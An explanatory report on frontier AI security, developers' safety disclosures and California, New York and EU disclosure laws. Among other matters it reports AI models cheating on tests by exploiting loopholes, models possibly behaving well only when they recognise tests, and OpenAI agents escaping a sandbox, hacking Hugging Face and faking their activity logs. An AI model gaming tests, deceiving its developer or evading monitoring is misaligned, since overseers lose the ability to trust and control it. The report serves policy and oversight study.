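Secrecy within the company could make this worse. Compartmentalisation is partly meant to reduce how many people have complete knowledge. At ISL4 and ISL5, an ordinary researcher would know about only one area of work, and the company would review what its staff publish. A researcher who suspected managers of misusing the model might have too little information to be sure, while the managers would be among the few who could see everything.

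Supporters of security have several answers. Theft rarely spreads power widely, because a state that steals a model will probably keep it secret for its own use. A thief who posts the weights online does spread power, but to criminals as well as everybody else. A company can also guard the weights without hiding that the model exists, what it can do or who is using it. And security rules can restrain the people in charge. Anthropic's advice for the industry, for example, covers insiders up to the chief executive, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards.

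These answers are convincing for weights but less so for know-how, since outsiders judging a model's safety may need to know something about how the company trained it. Rules that bind a chief executive also need someone outside management to enforce them.

The models most worth protecting from theft are also the ones whose owners most need outside supervision, because both the value of security and the risk of abuse of power depend on how long open-weight models take to catch up. If anyone can download an equal model after four months, preventing theft gains little time, and the owner's advantage is brief. If the lag is several years, preventing theft is much more valuable, but the owner also has several years in which to abuse the advantage.

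## What developers publish about safety, and what it leaves out

Outsiders who want to supervise a company with a powerful model get most of their information from the company itself, in four kinds of document.

| Document | When it appears | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before the models it covers, with later revisions | Which abilities call for which safeguards and security |
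| System card | With a new model | How the model did in tests, and what safeguards it has |
| Risk report | Every few months, or for one model | Why the company thinks the risk is acceptable |
| Incident report | After something goes wrong | What happened, why, and what the company changed |

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is mostly a list of test results, and readers often can't tell what the results mean for public safety. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analysis of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The analyst praised OpenAI for publishing its biology tests, but couldn't tell from them whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. In a risk report, by contrast, the company has to reach a conclusion and give its reasons, which outsiders can then dispute.

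An incident report contains the company's explanation as well as the facts, and the company may later back away from that explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. In it, Anthropic said that hacking by its Claude models was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter.

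### A worked example from August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the second in a series, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026, including an unreleased model called Model 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that two of the four risk ratings had worsened since the previous report, though neither rose above "low". The rating for misalignment (a model pursuing goals nobody intended) went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap that had lasted eleven months in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

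The misalignment section has the most explicit argument. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned model would need harmful goals, the ability to pursue them secretly, and a way past the company's defences. Anthropic argues that each of these is unlikely:

- **Ability:** its models probably lack strong covert capabilities.
- **Goals:** the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. Severe misalignment that affects a model in every situation, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". The kind that appears only in certain situations should also do little harm.
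- **Defences:** monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases. Anthropic is less confident about a model with hidden misalignment in every situation, which it thinks the defences are only "somewhat likely" to handle.

Anthropic cites four lines of evidence that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained these models, and its alignment test results. It considers each line enough on its own to make the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

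The combined strength of several lines of evidence depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic starts with even odds of hidden misalignment and that each line of evidence cuts those odds to a third. Four independent lines would reduce the estimate from 50% to about 1%. If all four had the same flaw and really counted as one, the estimate would fall only to 25%. Anthropic itself lists one possible shared flaw in its evidence, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could mislead the company about earlier models as well as the current one.

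Anthropic's report describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. Automated systems examine activity afterwards, other systems block some actions as they happen, and code changes go through review. The report also describes the limitations of this monitoring and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hardly an independent check because Anthropic develops Claude.

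In the public version of its section on automated AI research, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

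In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evidence for Anthropic's "low" rating had also weakened, because the company's best models had reached the top of its task-based tests, which could no longer measure further progress.

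These reports regularly contain redactions. Anthropic blacked out a whole appendix of its February 2026 report, including the appendix's title. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages that the public did not. Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for redacting text in an earlier pilot report: the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Outside readers can't tell which ground applies to a given redaction.

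Even so, the August report contains a lot that Anthropic could have kept quiet. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of the series, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he changed his mind because the company had volunteered so much new and sometimes alarming information. His favourable view assumes that Anthropic didn't leave out the worst of it without saying so.

### Who has to act on a report

Outside experts who read a safety report may find a mistake, which the company then has to correct. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to change the public version as a result. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what had changed. This is a documented case of outside criticism improving a safety report, but it is weaker evidence for what the public can do with a published document,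 because METR had also read the redacted passages and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

A written policy also makes it easier to notice when a company breaks its word. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final version, published a month after the model, left those thresholds out. Six other companies, including Mistral and MiniMax, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and had not done so. Anyone who compared the documents could see all this, but any penalty had to come from a regulator, customer or investor, and a voluntary promise doesn't oblige them to impose one.

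Governments and network defenders can use a report as a warning. Anthropic disclosed a large jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability before releasing the model, which Charnock and colleagues cite as evidence that early disclosure is practical. Defenders then had to find and fix the weaknesses in their own software. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that the model had been available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the announcement, so defenders could have started sooner.

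Competitors can copy good safety practices. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and twelve such policies existed by the end of 2025. Publication made copying possible, though governments also asked for these policies in Seoul. Bad practices can spread this way too. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company will point to a competitor's weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough.

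Pressure from customers and staff is the least well documented. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He told Axios that the institute's safety survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). He also took it as a good sign that more than half of the companies had answered, but participation had not grown. Five of nine companies answered in summer 2026, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight had answered the previous edition.

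Stanford University (2025) concluded that a company's openness depends mainly on how much the company chooses to value it, rather than on incentives across the industry. This is some evidence that outside pressure does not have much effect.

### How good the documents are

Three assessments score what companies publish, and each measures something different.

Stelling and colleagues scored only safety frameworks, on a scale from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

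Anthropic scored 34% overall, one point ahead of OpenAI. The weakest area was risk analysis, where even a company that copied every competitor's best practice would have scored only 39%. Hardly any frameworks included a way to find dangers the company had not already thought of. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

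The researchers had a possible conflict of interest because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They disclosed this and published the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the connection affected the results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a broader range of disclosures by thirteen companies. Seven of them prepared their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the rest, including Anthropic's. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the average score as 41 out of 100, while the university's news page gives 40. Both figures are well below the 2024 average of 58 and slightly above the 2023 average of 37.

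The researchers raised the standard for several indicators, added new ones and scored four companies for the first time, so this drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. The top score, 95, went to IBM, whose models are not among the most capable. The index measures openness in general, so a company can score well by being open about a model that poses little risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts assigned the grades after reading public material and the companies' survey answers.

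| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

The panel rated the leading companies fairly well on sharing information but much lower on existential safety, where it did not think they were doing nearly enough to prepare for controlling far more capable systems.

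Axios notes that several of the experts are known for their concerns about advanced AI, so a different panel might have been more generous. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safeguards. This objection is fair for some indicators but less convincing for catastrophic risk, because a customer who wants to do harm will not add safeguards.

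The institute and Stelling et al. ranked the five companies they both covered in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swapped places. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the scoring, but it is little evidence about whether the companies are safe, because both teams relied heavily on the companies' own documents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise says that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs.

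Developers with the same grade for information sharing can have models that behave very differently in tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measured how often models cheated by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, although both companies had received a B- for information sharing. Google's newer Gemini 4 models performed best on a different test, which measured whether hidden instructions could manipulate a model. Good documents are therefore a poor substitute for testing, and a single test is not enough either.

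### Rewriting a promise

A company can avoid breaking a safety commitment by changing it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks in general.

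Defenders of publication can reply that critics noticed the change only because the old promise was in writing. Anthropic also published its reasons, so people could argue about them. This defense is weaker for companies that change their frameworks without explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had weakened, and note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

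When Calvin included the dropped pledge to pause in a list of complaints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, countered with decisions that had disadvantaged the company, according to thezvi. These included supporting California's AI safety law, filtering biology questions very aggressively and delaying Mythos. They are good evidence that the company takes the risks seriously. But the pledge was supposed to be useful even to people who didn't trust the company's judgement, and a record of good decisions doesn't replace it.

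A pledge that a company can cancel on its own is best read as a statement of its current intentions. The company is most likely to change the pledge when keeping it becomes difficult, which is also when the public needs it most.

### Reasons not to look

A company that has to publish bad findings may avoid looking for them. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that pressure to disclose internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices. The same applies to testing for dangerous abilities. A company that never tests whether its model can help with a weapon has no embarrassing result to report, so its system card may look better than that of a more careful competitor.

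Confidential reporting reduces this problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep some findings private, which would make companies more willing to give them access. The company still has to worry about what a regulator will do with the information, and the public loses some of the benefit. Another approach is to ask companies which tests they ran and how much effort they put into them, so that missing tests are visible too. For example, Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they have deliberately tried to get a model past its monitors.

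Anthropic's disclosure of the eleven-month classifier gap shows that a company will sometimes publish an unflattering discovery. Outsiders can't tell how common this is, because they don't know which discoveries companies have withheld or which tests they decided not to run.

### What attackers and competitors could use

Some information is dangerous to publish even when the company has nothing to hide. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch violations. A general description of how a company trains its model to behave well seldom exposes a weakness, but a detailed description of the monitoring system could help a hacker or a misaligned model avoid it.

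They would therefore publish a summary and send the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. For models in internal use, the division would look roughly like this:

| Subject | Suitable for the public | Better shared in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; how the model's abilities differ from those of public models | Exact division of computing power; plans for unreleased models |
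| Use | Kinds of task, such as coding or producing training data | Where exactly the model works in the training process, and how independently |
| Safeguards | General types of monitoring and alignment training | How particular monitors work and how testers got past them |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Companies could publish some of the confidential items later. For instance, a company might tell reviewers immediately which model family a new system belongs to and tell everyone else after a short delay. It can also publish a rough figure in place of a sensitive one. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive on average, which did not require it to reveal how it divides its computing power.

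Sending details to a regulator in confidence gives thieves another target, which could be the easiest one if the regulator's security is weak. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) recommends that companies protect these reports as carefully as their internal secrets, particularly when the reports describe abilities that could help an attacker.

The strongest recent case for secrecy is that disclosure could help competitors. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He accepted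 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The argument is reasonable but also convenient, since the same details are valuable trade secrets. McCandlish also cited commercial sensitivity. Readers can't separate the two motives without seeing the text, so they have to rely on someone who has.

### Reports that come too late

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model to the public. By then they may have used the model internally for weeks or months, which carries risks of theft, misuse and sabotage. If they never release the model, they may never publish a system card. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast them even earlier.

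The gap between public and internal models can be large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR learned about. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Staff using the most capable of these estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews and may well be exaggerated, but a document about the latest public product would have left out much of what was happening.

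Tying reports to releases also affects their quality, because a company hurrying to launch a product is under pressure to rush the safety report it must finish first. A fixed schedule avoids this pressure. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. Laws in several places already require some periodic reporting on internal use.

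Suppose a company begins using a model internally on 1 January and releases it on 1 May. If the company publishes only a system card at release, the public learns about the model after four months. Reporting every 90 days would cut the longest wait to about three months plus the time needed to write the report. Reporting after each significant change could be much faster, but the company would have to decide which changes are significant, and frequent reports could also become rushed. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal to match the length of a report to the change in risk, so a company could mostly reaffirm its previous argument when little had changed.

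Even a promptly published report describes models as they were at an earlier date. METR's review of the August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but METR published it almost four months later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. An old report can still help people assess newer models if models improve slowly and companies leave a good safety margin. Faster progress makes it less useful. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of tests had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a six-month-old report is about as out of date as a year-old one used to be.

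Charnock and colleagues know that companies won't answer every question on their list at once, so they name four to start with:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for in its internal models, and how will it respond?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

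The last question is especially good because the answer is a number that outsiders can follow over time. If the proportion fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the public would learn that AI was working with much less supervision, even if the company's description of its safeguards hadn't changed.

Outsiders would still have to take the number on trust. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later count against them. This seems optimistic, because a false statement about an internal model counts against a company only if somebody finds out, and customers can't test a model they can't access. METR tried a more direct check for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the AI agents they were using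 internally.

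## Laws that require safety disclosure

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish their safety practices. Companies choose their own practices, but the state can fine a company that ignores them or misleads people about them. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to the governor. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's rules are more demanding.

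### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Performing that many operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion a second. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

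Computing power is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to danger. A company that distils a competitor's model can reproduce some of its abilities with much less training, and the law doesn't clearly count the computing power used to train the original. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

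SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
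- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The word "storage" is useful because it covers a model that is not in use but could be stolen from a company's servers. But the wording about human oversight leaves a gap. If a criminal gang used a stolen model to shut down a power grid and directed it closely throughout, the gang's oversight would seem to put the attack outside the definition.

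### What the public sees and what only the state sees

A large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents and the risks of internal use. Another is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, so this should include a model that is sold to the public but whose weights stay private. However, the company only has to describe its approach, so a policy at RAND's security level 1 (SL1) could meet the requirement, just as one at SL4 could.

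Companies must review their frameworks every year and may change them at any time. If a change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that outsiders can't tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. But nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for what counts as an adequate justification.

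A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this, so companies that already published thorough system cards had little to change.

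Internal use doesn't trigger a public report, because the law treats a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Large developers instead send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The three-month schedule is close to the 90-day reporting that Charnock and colleagues want, but the public can't read the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. Incident reports are exempt too. CalMatters (2025) reported that these reports would go to the governor and legislators instead, possibly with anything the company calls a trade secret removed.

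The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The prohibition appears to cover blog posts and interviews, because it isn't limited to the documents the law requires.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The explanations could help readers understand why a passage is blacked out, but the requirements apply only to documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, so a voluntary risk report may not be covered.

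Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. The penalties apply only to large developers and cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

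SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not punish a protected employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

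These whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but has less protection when reporting a serious danger where the company has broken no rule.

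### When a company has to report an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Large-scale death, injury or property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
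| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce it. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured, whereas catastrophic harm can consist entirely of property damage.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

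Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights on 1 March and the developer finds out on 10 March. Must the developer report the theft if nobody has been harmed so far?

If someone steals a copy of a model's weights and no one is killed or injured, SB 53 almost certainly does not require the developer to report it. The law's rule on stolen weights applies only when the theft results in death or injury. The theft also does not count as catastrophic harm. The law does include loss of intangible property, and the developer might value the weights at more than $1 billion, but it still has the original. The definition of catastrophic risk also requires the model to do something, and in this case a human stole the weights.

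The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't help. Read literally, SB 53 would not require a warning even if the developer believed the thief was about to use the model in an attack. Other laws might require one, and SB 53 leaves them in force.

If the thief's use of the model injures someone in September, the developer must report the theft within 15 days of discovering that it led to the injury. But the thief runs the model on private computers, so the developer may never discover the link. The state would then hear about the theft six months late or not at all.

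The answer could be different if the model did the copying. If a model tricked the company's monitors to send out its own weights, that would probably meet the definition of deception, so the company would have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

The state might also learn of an ordinary theft from an employee. The whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of model weights that results in property damage or loss. This broader definition affects which employees are protected, but not what the company must report. A security engineer who guards the weights should qualify for protection, and could go to the attorney general if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a serious enough danger to the public.

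According to the Assembly committee, late amendments limited some of the incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A narrow definition spares the state many minor reports, but it works badly for stolen weights. Nobody can retrieve a stolen copy, so a warning would be most useful before anyone gets hurt.

The definition was also too narrow to cover the most prominent AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law was not intended to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

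According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the incident slipped past the law because the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. But the exclusion covers only deception in tests designed to produce it, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Outside investigators reported later in August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deceiving the developer. Whether OpenAI had to report this therefore seems to depend on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute doesn't explain.

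### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds and incident categories almost word for word, so the developer in the example would not have to report the theft in New York either.

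The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act requires the developers of such models to assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models adequately. The safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

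| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
| For the public | Framework; report at each release | Same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
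| For the authority only | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | Same, plus ownership and contact details | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Security | Describe and follow the company's own practices for protecting weights | Same | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure, against attackers the company must specify |
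| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The Code explicitly counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that follows it would have five days to report the theft in the example, even though nobody had been hurt. The company's security goal must also cover at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. That is more than either American law requires, although the Code leaves the company considerable choice in how to reach the goal. The Code exempts a model from these security duties if a more capable open-weight model exists.

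The EU makes less of this information public. California and New York require companies to publish the framework itself, subject to redactions, while the Code requires only a summary, and only if publishing it would help assess or reduce the risk. The full documents go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so European officials can learn more than their American counterparts.

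New York's law differs from California's in small ways that could become important. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and it must send its internal-use summaries every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. The 72 hours start when the company has reason to believe an incident has occurred, so it can't delay reporting until it has finished investigating. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements, which might let it deal with unreported thefts of weights without waiting for the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department can pass incident reports to other parts of government, including the attorney general.

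### Enforcement and federal law in December 2026

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI for information. The California Department of Justice says it is also monitoring compliance with state law across the industry (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). By early December, Bonta did not appear to have sued any company for penalties under SB 53.

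The investigation could still be important for the law, even though the attack was apparently not reportable. A company can be fined for failing to follow its own framework even if no one was hurt, so Bonta could examine whether OpenAI kept its promises about testing and internal use.

Compliance is hard to judge from outside. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the governor and legislature on the incidents it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so they may show how often companies report incidents but not which companies do.

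No federal law has replaced these state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. A federal law could override SB 53, as its text acknowledges, but a president's instructions to federal departments don't repeal a state law.

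The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. The full text of this version was not yet public at the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

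Technology companies want a single national standard because conflicting state rules cost money to follow. This is a fair concern, although California and New York have mostly avoided such conflicts by using the same definitions. Opponents think federal rules would quickly go out of date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia on a proposal to override state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says states may still move faster than Congress.

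### What the companies wrote

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers hacking, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

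SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably not enforceable in the same way. The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, for example, was part of that voluntary policy. The law's ban on misleading statements still applies to what the company says about the policy, so Anthropic may abandon a voluntary promise as long as it doesn't claim to be keeping it.

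Having two documents lets a company be more ambitious in its voluntary policy, because it doesn't risk a fine for missing a goal set there. But readers can easily mistake the voluntary policy for the binding document, and the company's lawyers have a strong incentive to put as little as possible into the binding one.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both the Californian and the European rules. It is more specific about security than the company's older Preparedness Framework, so legal duties may have produced some useful detail. California lets OpenAI leave out which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. The European Code requires OpenAI to identify them, but it could do so confidentially to the AI Office.

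Both documents are modest evidence that the laws have led companies to put more of their practices in writing, but not that the companies are now more secure, because most of the measures they describe could have existed already.

### Binding promises that companies write themselves

Supporters of SB 53 argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that companies know the most about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report Ziosi wrote with twelve others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people unprotected if they wait. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so the group had close ties to the organisations it wrote about.

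The law can make a company's clear promises legally binding. If a company's framework says that two people must approve any access to the weights, and a manager lets an engineer in alone, the company is now in violation even if nothing happens to the weights. Before 2026, this would have been an embarrassment at most. The law also prevents companies from staying silent. xAI broke only a voluntary promise when it released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, but a frontier developer that did the same today would break the law.

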